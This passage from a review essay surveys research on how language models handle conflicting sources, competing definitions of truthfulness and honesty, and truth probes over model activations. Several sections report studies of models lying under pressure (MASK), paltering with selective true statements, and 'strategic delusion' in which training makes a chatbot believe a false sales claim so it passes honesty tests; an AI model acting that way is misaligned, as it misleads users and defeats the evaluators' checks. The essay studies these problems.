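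Claude's choice was not obviously bad science. The two assignments differed by only one constraint, and a biologist might also doubt a record that contradicts much of what is known. Zeevi and colleagues accept this and do not treat following the constraints as always more correct. The reports were also artificial, and GPT-5.6 Sol had helped write the experiments behind them. Still, the results show that a model can decide against a surprising finding because of how a report describes it, even when the underlying evidence is unchanged.

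### How the written answer leaves out a conflict

In the last stage, the model turns the passages into a reply. *WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) tested models on pairs of contradictory passages from Wikipedia and found that all the models struggled to write answers that reflected the contradiction. They struggled most when noticing the contradiction took some reasoning.

Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus or Conflict?*, built a more detailed test, NatConfQA, from fact-checked claims about climate and health. It has 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without. Each question comes with an average of 5.6 passages of about 250 words. Annotators marked which pairs of answers conflicted, so the test can show whether a reply identifies the actual disagreement. For example, a question about the effects of aspartame has some answers that nobody disputes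 and others that researchers still debate.

The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-4o conveyed 38% of the conflicts and OpenAI's o3, the best of the eight, conveyed 68%. The models rarely reported conflicts that weren't there. Instructing the models to point out any conflicts raised GPT-4o's score to 65% and o3's to 84%, and the other six also improved.

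The instruction helped least on questions that mixed disputed and undisputed answers, where the models' average score rose from 46% to 53%. It also slightly lowered the quality of answers to questions without conflict. Another model graded the replies, but people who graded a sample found the same improvement.

Nachshoni and colleagues also read 160 of the replies to see how conflicts got lost. Half of them contained an error. Most commonly, in 42% of cases, the model gave a single answer and ignored the rest. In 17%, it merged the answers into something more general, sometimes by averaging numbers. If one source attributes 0.45°C of warming to greenhouse gases and another 0.8°C, the average is 0.625°C, which neither source supports. In 13%, the model invented information that seemed to reconcile the sources. For example, it could explain a contradiction by a difference in dates that no passage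 mentions. This error is hard to spot because the reply appears to deal with the disagreement.

Sometimes a model identifies a conflict while reasoning and then omits it from the reply. In the multiple-choice test by Luo and colleagues, only about a third of the models' short justifications mentioned that the text contradicted what the models had learned in training. Gemini and the two open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justifications. Chatbots often hide the reasoning by default, so a user would not learn of the conflict. Claude, by contrast, mentioned conflicts mostly in the justification.

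### Why each type of conflict needs a different reply

A reply that mentions every disagreement isn't always better. If one page gives an outdated number of countries that recognise same-sex marriage, the reader needs the current number and not a debate between the pages. Cattan and colleagues therefore sorted search results into five types and defined a suitable reply for each. They then checked how often replies from Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning switched on, took the suitable form:

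| Type | Example | Suitable reply | Ordinary prompt | Model told the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | One direct answer | 78% | 90% |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? | Combine the partial answers | 83% | 95% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Summarise the debate neutrally | 36% | 88% |
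| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the latest answer | 74% (with misinformation) | 80% (with misinformation) |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Ignore the wrong source | see above | see above |

The annotators separated complementary information from real disputes by asking whether one person could reasonably agree with all the sources. For example, someone can accept both that buses are faster in one city and that cars are faster in another. Pages about prescription charges in different parts of the UK are complementary in the same way.

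Gemini did worst on conflicting opinions and research. It either gave only one view or presented several but clearly favoured one. On questions with a settled answer, it often hedged unnecessarily. Telling it to hedge either more or less would therefore fix one kind of error but worsen the other.

Telling the model which type of conflict it faced improved its replies on every type, so it can write a suitable answer once it is given the type. Identifying the type is harder, and the best model did so correctly for 65% of questions. When models had to predict the type before answering, their overall scores rose by about 9 points on average, compared with 24 points when the researchers supplied the correct type. A language model graded these replies, and it agreed with human judgements on 89 of 100 examples.

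The third type combines two situations that call for different treatment. A neutral summary suits a question about values, such as whether people are fundamentally good. But when studies disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes, the reader also needs to know which studies are stronger. Summarising a large trial and a weak one in the same neutral tone would make them seem equally reliable.

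### Weighing sources by a prior

Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed rule for resolving conflicts can work everywhere, because sources are more reliable in some settings than in others. Their measure gives a system +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If π is the share of documents that lead to the right answer, the average score of a fixed rule is

S = π × (score when the document is right) + (1 − π) × (score when it is wrong)

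A rule that always follows the document scores 2π − 1, where π is the share of documents that are right. It scores 0.8 when 90% of documents are right and −0.5 when only 25% are. If the model's own knowledge is right 60% of the time, whatever the document says, always trusting that knowledge scores 0.2 in both settings. A system given π can use whichever rule scores higher in each setting.

The size of the disagreement doesn't indicate which source to trust. AdaCAD, an existing method, gives a document more weight the more it changes the model's predictions. In GRACE, the average weight on wrong documents was almost the same whether Llama knew the right answer (0.375) or not (0.367). On questions that Llama could answer alone, wrong documents led to wrong answers 70% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 20% for the ordinary model.

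The proposed system instead asks the model to write down what it knows before it answers. It does this six times, because a model tends to repeat facts it knows and vary those it guesses. A small trained network estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and the model then states what the document says, what it knows itself and how the two relate. Finally, another small program gives each possible answer a probability and adjusts the answers that come from the document:

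log-odds after = log-odds before + logit(π) − logit(π₀)

Here logit(π) means ln(π/(1 − π)), and π₀ is the share of right documents in the program's training data, which was 25%. Suppose the program assigns the document's answer a 40% chance of being right. If the user says that 75% of documents are right in their setting, the odds rise ninefold and the probability becomes 86%. The program commits to an answer only above 50%, so it would now answer instead of refusing.

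On GRACE, the system scored 45.3 with Qwen, and the best other method scored 29.4. With Llama, the scores were 35.0 and 27.5. Each score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Across settings with different shares of right documents, the system led by up to 26 points and was never significantly worse than the best alternative. However, the researchers had set π to the true share of right documents, which someone searching the web would not know.

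A harder, external test with predictions registered in advance used ClashEval, in which 89% of the documents contain altered facts. With Llama, the system beat two methods built for such conflicts by 12 and 26 points, but its score of −29.1 means it still gave many more wrong answers than right ones. A method that did not use the documents and left 62% of the questions unanswered scored higher, at −9.5. The system was also badly overconfident, assigning an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On questions about housing law, where the model usually lacked the knowledge to correct a document, the system with Qwen scored 2.0, while an ordinary prompt scored 11.4.

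### Disclosing the conflict

Luo and colleagues want models to tell the user about a conflict, whichever source they follow. A user who learns that a document contradicts well-established knowledge can check it, even if the model chose the wrong side. Their standard covers whether the model does the task, flags the disputed claim, corrects it, shows which statements come from the document, and lets the user verify them. If the model refuses the task, it should suggest an alternative.

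To test how often models meet this standard, the researchers took 86 questions from psychology, economics and health that all five models could answer reliably. They generated false documents in the style of social media posts, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers, and asked the models to use them in realistic tasks. Some tasks had low stakes, such as updating personal notes, and others had high stakes, such as drafting an official leaflet.

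GPT-5.4 usually carried out the task, and it corrected the false claim more often than the other models. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more high-stakes tasks, but when it complied, it was less likely to flag the problem. As a group, the models were not noticeably more likely to flag a conflict when the stakes were higher. The plausibility of the claim mattered much more. The models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are least likely to catch.

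In the multiple-choice test, models that mentioned a conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. This doesn't show that disclosure made them more accurate, because a model may both flag and reject a claim it finds implausible. Luo and colleagues did not test a way to increase disclosure. They used no system prompt, so their results don't show how much disclosure would rise with better instructions. Nachshoni and colleagues got gains by adding one instruction, which suggests that part of the problem is easy to fix, at least when the conflict is between passages in the prompt.

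The two proposals suit different questions. Weighing by a prior improved accuracy when each question had a right answer and the model had enough information to contradict the document. It has no obvious use when people disagree about whether patients should pay for prescriptions, because we can't say what share of the documents is "right" about that. Disclosure needs no estimate of π and can apply to disputes about values, but it leaves the user to judge between the sources. Luo and colleagues have so far tested disclosure only with false documents, where an objection was justified.

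## What it could mean for a language model to be truthful

A chatbot whose sources disagree can pick a side, hedge or report both views. Researchers define truthfulness in several ways, and the definition determines which of these responses counts as truthful. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models*, require an honest model to recognise what it does and doesn't know and to express its knowledge faithfully. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines honesty as the capacity to state both what a model believes and what is accurate. A model that has learned a misconception can't do both on that subject, because what it believes is inaccurate.

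Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate these ideas. A truthful system avoids false statements, and an honest one avoids statements it doesn't believe. Other possible standards are agreement with experts, calibrated confidence, avoiding falsehoods that a system should have recognised, and reporting who claims what. Four questions show how the six standards differ:

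- Is carbon dioxide the main driver of climate change? The evidence is settled, but many people believe otherwise.
- Does a higher minimum wage reduce employment? Economists disagree.
- Do patients in the UK pay for prescriptions? Many do in England, but prescriptions are free in the other three nations.
- Should patients pay for prescriptions? People disagree because of their values.

### Statements that match the world

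Evans and colleagues define a perfectly truthful system as one that makes a statement only if it is true. For every statement S,

states(S) ⇒ is true(S)

Some researchers use an everyday notion of truth, on which "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. In practice, they call a system truthful if it rarely says anything false.

A false statement can do harm whatever the reason behind it. Someone who believes a chatbot's false claim that their insurance excludes a treatment may go without the treatment. If people can't tell a chatbot's false statements from its true ones, they can protect themselves only by ignoring both. Outsiders can also check a statement, such as one about carbon dioxide, without examining the model that made it.

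A check for truthfulness must compare the model's statement with the world, not just with the model's sources. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts a statement as truthful if it agrees with either. But if a retrieved page gives an out-of-date prescription charge, a model that repeats it agrees with the page and misinforms the reader.

This standard gives little guidance when nobody knows the answer. A flat "yes" to a question about the minimum wage may be true for a particular country and wage level, but an evaluator can't confirm it. A model that says nothing never violates the standard, so developers also need to make the model state truths when people ask for them.

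Whether a chatbot's answer to "Should patients pay?" counts as truthful depends on whether value claims can be true at all. Moral realists think that some are true regardless of what anyone believes. Non-cognitivists think that value claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false. If the non-cognitivists are right, a rule to state only truths forbids both "patients should pay" and "patients should not pay", while a rule to avoid falsehoods permits both. If the realists are right, at most one of the two is true, but people have no agreed way to find out which. Either way, a developer can't determine what the chatbot should reply by comparing statements with the world.

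### Agreement with experts

Evaluators could instead check whether an answer agrees with most experts on the subject. Most people rely on experts to learn that carbon dioxide drives climate change, and evaluators can look up the expert view and use it as an answer key. Evans and colleagues similarly treat a question as settled if the vast majority of people who investigate it thoroughly agree.

Expert agreement can be evidence that a claim is true, but it doesn't make the claim true, so this standard can conflict with the truth. If agreement made claims true, smoking would have started to cause cancer only when enough doctors accepted that it did, and a researcher who challenged the consensus would be wrong by definition, however good her data. Some facts do depend on what people decide. The weekly payment to asylum seekers in catered accommodation is £9.95 because the government set it at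 that amount. Even then, expert opinion doesn't determine the payment.

Jones and Bergen (2024) describe researchers' notion of what is true as provisional and often socially constructed in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*. This is a good reason for evaluators to be careful about what they label false, but it doesn't mean that a consensus is always right.

If consensus is only evidence, its strength depends on how the experts reached it. Ten experts who rely on the same study provide less evidence than ten who each ran their own. Consensus can also form slowly, and under a consensus standard, a model can't pass on a correct warning until most experts accept it. Evans and colleagues mention that a public health agency would have had difficulty in mid-2020 if its AI system had told people that COVID-19 was airborne.

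Experts disagree about the minimum wage, so a model can match expert opinion only by saying so. Experts can estimate how charging patients for medicines affects their use, but that expertise doesn't settle whether sick people should pay.

### Saying what the model believes

Honesty replaces truth with belief in the formula:

states(S) ⇒ believes(S)

Truthfulness could mean that a model says what it believes, which would separate lies from mistakes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model says under pressure to lie with the belief it gives in response to another prompt, and counts a mismatch as a lie. It then compares that belief with the facts to measure accuracy. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a test of accuracy alone could miss lying.

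An honest model can still be wrong. A model that believes carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change would be dishonest if it said otherwise. Judging honesty also requires a way to identify a model's beliefs, and researchers disagree about whether language models have any. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty is "operationally undefined" when researchers can't tell what a model assesses as true.

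Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness partly because it avoids this problem. They also argue that a developer who wanted a system to lie could build one whose beliefs nobody can interpret, so evaluators could never prove dishonesty. Responsibility may also be unclear. Suppose a company's spokesperson sincerely repeats a claim that her colleagues know to be false. She hasn't lied, but the company has misled people. A network of AI systems could mislead people in the same way without any system in it contradicting its own beliefs.

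Their most distinctive argument is about what they call strategic delusion. Suppose a company rewards a sales chatbot for claiming that a hat blocks all ultraviolet light, and penalises it for saying anything it doesn't believe. Training could satisfy both rules by making the chatbot believe the claim. The chatbot would then pass every honesty test and still mislead customers. A developer could even induce such a belief deliberately, and only in certain conversations.

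They still want evaluators to test honesty as a supplement, because a system that says only what it believes is less likely to tell its rare falsehoods in order to do harm. Their case for truthfulness is also weaker on topics such as the minimum wage, because an evaluator who doesn't know the answer can't compare the statement with the truth either.

### Calibrated confidence

A calibrated model, whose confidence matches its accuracy, can respond to an open question without presenting an answer as fact. For example, it could respond to a yes-or-no question about the minimum wage by giving "yes" a 60% chance of being right.

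Evans and colleagues point out that a calibrated model can still deceive. Suppose a model can recognise that nine claims are true and a tenth is false, but assigns 90% probability to each. Nine of the ten are true, so it is perfectly calibrated. But it leaves readers slightly underconfident about the nine true claims and badly misled about the false one.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, shows this. Here it is (9 × 0.1² + 0.9²)/10 = 0.09, and it would be 0 if the model gave the true claims 100% and the false one 0%. But a single important falsehood can have little effect on the score over a long record. If a model gives 100% to 999 true claims and one false one, its score is only 0.001, even though the false claim could be the only one that affected a major decision.

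A calibrated answer can also be unhelpful. If 80% of the people who ask about prescriptions live in England, a model could correctly report an 80% chance that the English rules apply, but the reader would learn more from the rules for all four nations. Evaluators can't measure calibration on whether patients *should* pay, because they have no outcome to compare with the model's confidence.

### Avoiding negligent falsehoods

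Evans and colleagues propose penalising models for "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that AI systems of the time could have recognised as such. The standard relies on likelihood because evaluators don't know every truth, and it considers what AI systems could have recognised because models can't know everything either. The model's reason for making the statement doesn't matter.

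To judge an answer, evaluators would split it into claims and interpret each in context. If a claim is ambiguous, they would weight each reading by how likely listeners are to understand it that way. Suppose 60% of listeners take "patients in the UK pay for prescriptions" as a claim about all four nations, which is false, and 40% take it as a claim about some patients, which is true. If a false reading scores 0 for accuracy and a true one scores 1, the claim scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. Replacing "the UK" with "England" would remove the ambiguity.

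They would then estimate how likely the claim is to be false, using all available evidence, including evidence that appeared after the model answered. A confidently worded claim needs more support than a tentative one.

Finally, they would decide whether the model was negligent. They would consider what information it had and what its developer should have given it, and compare it with other AI systems, for example by putting similar systems in the same situation. If almost all other sales chatbots describe a hat's protection more accurately, or say that they don't know, the false claim is negligent. Judging a chatbot only against its own abilities would give companies a reason to deploy weak systems.

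Another method uses a group of benchmark systems trained to predict the evaluators' accuracy scores. A statement is negligent if both the evaluators' score and the benchmark's score fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3:

| False claim | Evaluators' score | Benchmark's score | Negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change | 0.02 | 0.05 | Yes |
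| A claim about a newly studied protein | 0.10 | 0.60 | No |

The second claim is probably false, but AI systems of the time could not detect this. As the benchmark systems improve, making the same claim could become negligent.

This dependence on other systems is also a weakness, because comparing them won't expose a misconception they all repeat. GPT-3's answer that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis could have passed in 2021 if competing systems had given the same answer. Evans and colleagues suggest that evaluators could build their own system for comparison, though this would be expensive for many subjects.

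### What the standard allows on contested questions

Evans and colleagues suggest that flatly stating that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment could count as negligent. A model could instead say that minimum wages don't seem to reduce employment much in most places, and add that many people interpret the evidence differently. It could also report surveys of economists or summarise the arguments.

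A statement can include a probability and still be a confident claim. "I have considered all the evidence, and God is exactly 72% likely to exist" implies that consulting anyone else would be pointless. By contrast, Evans and colleagues want to allow a model to say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it adds that almost all scientists disagree. Their reason is that a consensus can be mistaken and somebody has to be able to challenge it.

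The result could be a caveat on every sentence, which readers might come to ignore. Evans and colleagues expect people to prefer systems that use caveats sparingly. They also concede that caveats may not protect readers from a skilled deceiver, and suggest requiring a model to state the consensus whenever its answer differs from it. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the words "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in an answer. But the participants saw a few short explanations, and people who read caveats every day may pay less attention to them.

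### Who would evaluate the statements

Certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would judge statements that people challenged afterwards. If a system states a negligent falsehood once in 1,000 inputs, certifiers need thousands of test inputs to estimate the rate. Their tests also may not resemble real conversations. Adjudicators can examine real conversations, but only if somebody has recorded them.

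A certifier's overall score must also prevent many small inaccuracies from outweighing one serious lie. Evans and colleagues suggest scoring each statement's falsity as

(1 − accuracy)ᵃ

and raising a to give severe falsehoods more weight. Ten half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 add up to 5 when a is 1, compared with 1 for an outright lie. When a is 5, the half-truths add up to only 0.31 and the lie still counts as 1.

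To limit costs, software could check most statements, and panels of experts or randomly chosen citizens could judge a few. If the software learned to predict the panels' decisions, their careful judgement of a small sample could improve evaluation as a whole. Evaluators would still have trouble with a system that understood a subject better than they did. They could penalise its correct claims, or accept claims they can't check and so allow it to lie.

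### How the standard could entrench error

Evans and colleagues worry that governments or political groups could use these bodies for censorship and propaganda. For example, a ruling party could appoint sympathetic judges. Their biased decisions could last long after they left, because later judges could treat those decisions as precedents and evaluators could rely on AI systems that had passed earlier tests. Incompetence could have a similar effect. Certifiers could also abuse their position by approving only systems trained to hold particular views.

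The danger is greatest for contested claims, where the evidence is weakest and people have the most reason to influence the verdict. Evans and colleagues therefore propose letting models express almost any opinion with a suitable caveat. A model could even say that the official evaluators would probably consider its next claim false, and that it is making the claim so that people can reconsider it. Evans and colleagues also want adjudicators to base decisions on evidence rather than precedent, and to revise those decisions when the evidence changes.

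Having several evaluation bodies would make it harder for one group to control them all, but easier for some group to capture at least one. Evans and colleagues also consider decentralised bodies modelled on Wikipedia or prediction markets, but do not settle on a design.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) would give the public more control. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, they argue that the law should require companies to reduce "careless speech", their term for plausible, confident answers that contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. The law should also require companies to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes, they argue. In a statement published by the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter calls for "public governance of truth in LLMs".

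Democratic processes suit some of the decisions involved, such as how much error to tolerate in medical advice, but are less suited to factual questions. A vote can't change how a minimum wage affects employment, so a democratic body would need to follow the evidence even when most voters disagreed with it.

### Reporting who claims what

A model can avoid endorsing a disputed claim, including one about values, by reporting that somebody made it. "The health minister said that patients should pay" can be true whether or not patients should pay. But a model that presents a few dissenters alongside the majority of climate scientists can attribute every claim correctly and still leave readers thinking that the scientists are evenly divided.

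In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a design called Scientist AI, which would record claims in its training data as things that people said, and then estimate whether those claims are true. They use "honest" to mean calibrated, fair and non-strategic, so an honest system can still make mistakes.

The first step, called epistemic contextualization, would turn raw sources into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements would become factual records. Most other text would become records of the form "agent A asserted x", with the source and date. For example, the record "the Flat Earth Society claimed in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards" would be true even though the claim itself is false.

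The system would then represent the truth of x as a separate, unobserved variable. Whenever a record contains "A asserted x", the system must consider whether A said it partly because x is true. It estimates the probability of x from the whole collection of records, so sources that are often wrong can carry less weight. A user who asks about x should get this estimate rather than a prediction of what people would say.

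In a simplified version of the running example, suppose "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, and each source is independent and right 60% of the time. Every "yes" multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every "no" divides them by 1.5. With 70 documents against 30, the odds of "yes" are 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million to one. If 61 of the "yes" documents copied one press release, they count as one source, so the count is ten against 30 and the odds are 1.5⁻²⁰, or about 3,300 to one against "yes". A model trained only to predict the text would give "yes" a probability of 0.7 in both cases.

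These odds depend heavily on the assumptions. Real sources are rarely independent, and a system that missed the copying would be almost certain of the wrong answer. Bengio and colleagues expect true facts to emerge because one fact can explain many statements by different people in different languages. They acknowledge that developers would have to test this in a working system. One test would be to ask the system both whether x is true and whether people have said x, then compare its answers.

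They also respond to the objection that their method seems to assume either that contested claims have definite truth values or that they don't, both of which are controversial. They reply that everyone can accept that "agent A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false, whatever their views on torture. They claim accuracy only for statements with definite truth values and don't promise that the system would discover moral truths.

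This reply works for storing the text but not for answering questions about it. The system can record that a minister said patients should pay, whether or not value claims can be true. But if a user asks whether patients should pay, the system's answer has to depend on whether that claim can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues would treat "Red is the best color" as a statement about somebody's preference. Their method therefore has to separate preferences from claims about the world, which requires a position on the question philosophers disagree about, whether value claims can be true.

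The paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Developers also could not simply add the method to existing chatbots, because the proposed system would not start from a pretrained language model.

### The six standards compared

The table shows how each standard treats the four questions:

| Standard | Carbon dioxide | Minimum wage | Prescription charges in the UK | Whether patients should pay |
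|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the world | "Yes" passes | Nobody can confirm "yes" or "no" | The correct rule for each nation passes | Depends on whether value claims can be true |
| Matches expert consensus | "Yes" passes | "Economists disagree" passes | The correct rule for each nation passes | Expertise doesn't settle it |
| States the model's belief | Either answer passes if the model believes it | Either answer passes if the model believes it | Even an outdated rule passes if the model believes it | The model's view passes, if it has one |
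| Has calibrated confidence | High confidence in "yes" fits the evidence | Moderate confidence fits the evidence | A probability based on where users live can pass | No outcome to score |
| Avoids negligent falsehoods | A confident "no" fails | A confident "yes" or "no" can fail | An unqualified "yes" may fail | An opinion with a caveat passes |
| Reports who claims what | An accurate list of both sides passes, even if it misleads | A report of both sides passes | The official rule for each nation passes | A report of both sides passes |

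No single standard is useful for all four questions. Attributing each claim to its source works best for the value dispute and worst for carbon dioxide, where readers need to know which side is right. The reverse is true of truthfulness and expert consensus. A chatbot would therefore need to identify why people disagree before it could meet the appropriate standard, but the best model that Cattan and colleagues tested identified the type of conflict for only 65% of questions.

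### Misleading with true statements

An answer can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Asked about the minimum wage, a model could describe five real studies that found job losses and leave out five equally good ones that found none. Each statement would be true, and the model might believe all of them and attribute each finding correctly.

Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression. *JANUS* (2026), a test of factually grounded but distorted answers, draws on earlier studies of human communication, which found that people's judgements could change with the order of the arguments, the precision of the numbers or the choice between two equivalent descriptions. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) adds that a model can cite real sources selectively or quote them accurately but out of context. A list of genuine sources is therefore weak evidence that an answer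 is balanced.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on human feedback correlated with more frequent and more harmful paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Prompting models to reason step by step also increased paltering. A model trained to avoid false statements could therefore still learn to mislead.

If truthfulness applies only to individual statements, the one-sided answer about the minimum wage is truthful. If it also depends on what a reader will conclude, evaluators have to judge whole answers and predict how people will understand them. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid misleading people, but they leave this out of their main standard because it is too vague to enforce. Every answer omits something, and Jones and Bergen doubt that there is always a clear line between selecting facts to support a case and manipulating people. An omission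 matters most when the missing fact would change the reader's conclusion. For example, telling someone in Cardiff that "many patients in England pay for prescriptions" leaves out the rule that applies to them, which is that prescriptions are free in Wales.

Evans and colleagues suggest that users could expose such omissions with follow-up questions, a method they call truthfulness amplification. A user could ask whether a day of independent research would change their mind, or whether a trusted auditor would call the answer misleading. If the auditor has a public record of similar judgements, evaluators can check the model's reply, and a false "no" would be a negligent falsehood. The method works only if the model answers such questions and the user thinks to ask them. A user who reads a fluent, accurate account of five studies may have no reason to suspect that the model left out five others.

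## Whether a language model has beliefs to report

To call a model's statement dishonest, evaluators have to show that the model did not believe it. The belief must therefore be separate from the statement, because a model that believed whatever it said could never be dishonest.

In the running example, the model answers "yes" to about 70% of the people who ask and "no" to the other 30%. If its belief is its most likely answer, 30% of its replies are dishonest. If its belief is a 70% probability, an unqualified "yes" or "no" misreports it. If it has no belief on the question, neither reply is a lie.

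*Are language models rational?* (2024) offers a simple argument that models have beliefs. Models reliably answer many questions correctly, so people naturally say that a model knows, for example, that Paris is the capital of France. Almost all philosophers accept that anyone who knows something also believes it. But this argument helps little with contested claims, since often nobody knows the answer.

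### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for beliefs in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes a text. Economists can learn what a person believes by offering a choice of bets, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and change every activation inside an open model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, which a pattern of activations can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

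- Accuracy: the pattern should mostly mark true claims as true on subjects where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise, beliefs would not help to explain why the model performs well.
- Coherence: the pattern should roughly follow the rules of logic and probability. If "Paris is in France" gets 0.95, "Paris is not in France" should get about 0.05, and rewording a claim should not change its value.
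- Uniformity: the same way of reading the activations should work across subjects, such as cities, numbers and medicines.
- Use: the model should rely on the pattern when it produces text. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it should become less likely to recommend an umbrella in the rain.

Researchers can't test a model's accuracy on contested claims because they have no agreed answers to check against. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from accuracy tests for this reason. Coherence is easier to test. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the probabilities a model gives to "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Uniformity, meaning that a method works consistently across topics, matters most for contested claims, because researchers have to check the method on settled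 facts and then trust it on disputed ones.

Behaviour can also provide evidence that a model uses a belief. If it does, a single number for how strongly it holds that belief should predict its answers to several questions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests this in kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. It finds that the probabilities models state in words are fairly good measures of belief, especially in highly capable models.

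### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false. They run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 4,096 numbers per statement. They then fit a simple classifier, often of the form

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose there were only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of 0. The weighted sum would be 2.5, and the probe would give the statement a 92% probability of being true. Researchers call w a truth direction because moving the activations along it raises the probability the probe assigns.

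Early results were encouraging. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that searched, without true or false labels, for a pattern that was coherent across statements and their negations. Marks and Tegmark argued in 2023 that models represent truth along a line. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark showed that truth directions generalised across topics and sentence structures.

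Other evidence suggests that probes detect what a model has learned, not only what is true. *Believe It or Not* reports that when researchers implanted false claims in models through finetuning, truth probes scored those claims as closer to known truths than to known falsehoods.

### Why probes may fail to generalise

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two of the early methods and found that simple negations could make them unreliable. Azaria and Mitchell's probe had been trained on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France". It was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The method of Burns and colleagues also gave unreliable results when negations changed the wording.

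A probe can pass its tests by detecting something other than truth. Most settled facts are also easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so a probe trained on them may detect either of those properties instead. Adding negations to the training data does not solve this problem. Contested claims make it worse, because a claim can be popular or frequently repeated without being true.

Newer experiments qualify the objection about negation. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of four models. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" got the negated versions almost exactly backwards. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negations well, but probes generalised much less well to statements that took several steps to check, such as claims about how many cities in a list are in Germany.

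Models also seem to represent truth in an only partly uniform way. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compares five kinds of truth, including empirical, logical and ethical truth. Probes trained on one kind often transferred poorly to another, but probes trained on all five performed well. This suggests that models have both general and specialised truth directions.

### True, false and neither

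A probe with only two labels has no category for a claim the model knows nothing about. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) add a third label for such claims and reject three assumptions behind most earlier probes.

One assumption behind probes for truth is that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of a single line, so whatever isn't true must be false. Another is that human labels match what the model has learned. A person can check a map and label "Bissau is in Congo" false, but the model may never have read about Bissau. A third is that the last token contains the whole signal. In "Boston is in the US.", a typical probe reads only the full stop, though the claim is already complete at "US".

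Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call a claim true for a model if the model's support for it reaches a threshold, and false if the model's support for its negation does. Otherwise, the claim is "neither". Their probe examines all the tokens in a statement and finds the few that carry a signal. It combines three classifiers, each of which separates one category from the other two, and can return more than one label when the signal is unclear.

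The researchers tested 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on about 22,700 statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For the "neither" category, they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Older probes often labelled these statements as true or false with high confidence. Asking the models directly didn't solve the problem, because they tended to overuse one label. The new probe separated the three categories better and transferred best to subjects it had not been trained on.

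The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, and "neither" had its own signal. The researchers also tested whether the model uses the "true" direction by shifting activations along it. The shift changed the probability of the correct next word more than that of a random word. The standardised effect was 0.44, compared with 0.16 for an older probe based on the difference between average activations for true and false statements.

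### Missing knowledge or disagreement?

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad mention contested claims as another kind of statement that may be neither true nor false for a model, but they did not test any. Their results therefore show a signal for missing knowledge, which may differ from any signal for disagreement. The following invented numbers show why their definition doesn't separate the two. The threshold is 0.8, and support for a claim and its negation need not add up to 1:

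| What the model has learned | Support for the claim | Support for its negation | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim is settled | 0.95 | 0.03 | True |
| Sources disagree | 0.50 | 0.45 | Neither |
| Nothing about the subject | 0.05 | 0.05 | Neither |

The threshold matters too. A claim with 0.70 support against 0.30 is "neither" at a threshold of 0.8 but "true" at 0.6.

The probe could also be reacting to unfamiliar words such as "Staakess". *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) found that statements about invented things generally disturbed models' truth judgements more than statements about familiar fictional things did. Its analyses suggest that wording alone is unlikely to explain this, which supports interpreting "neither" as a sign that the model lacks knowledge.

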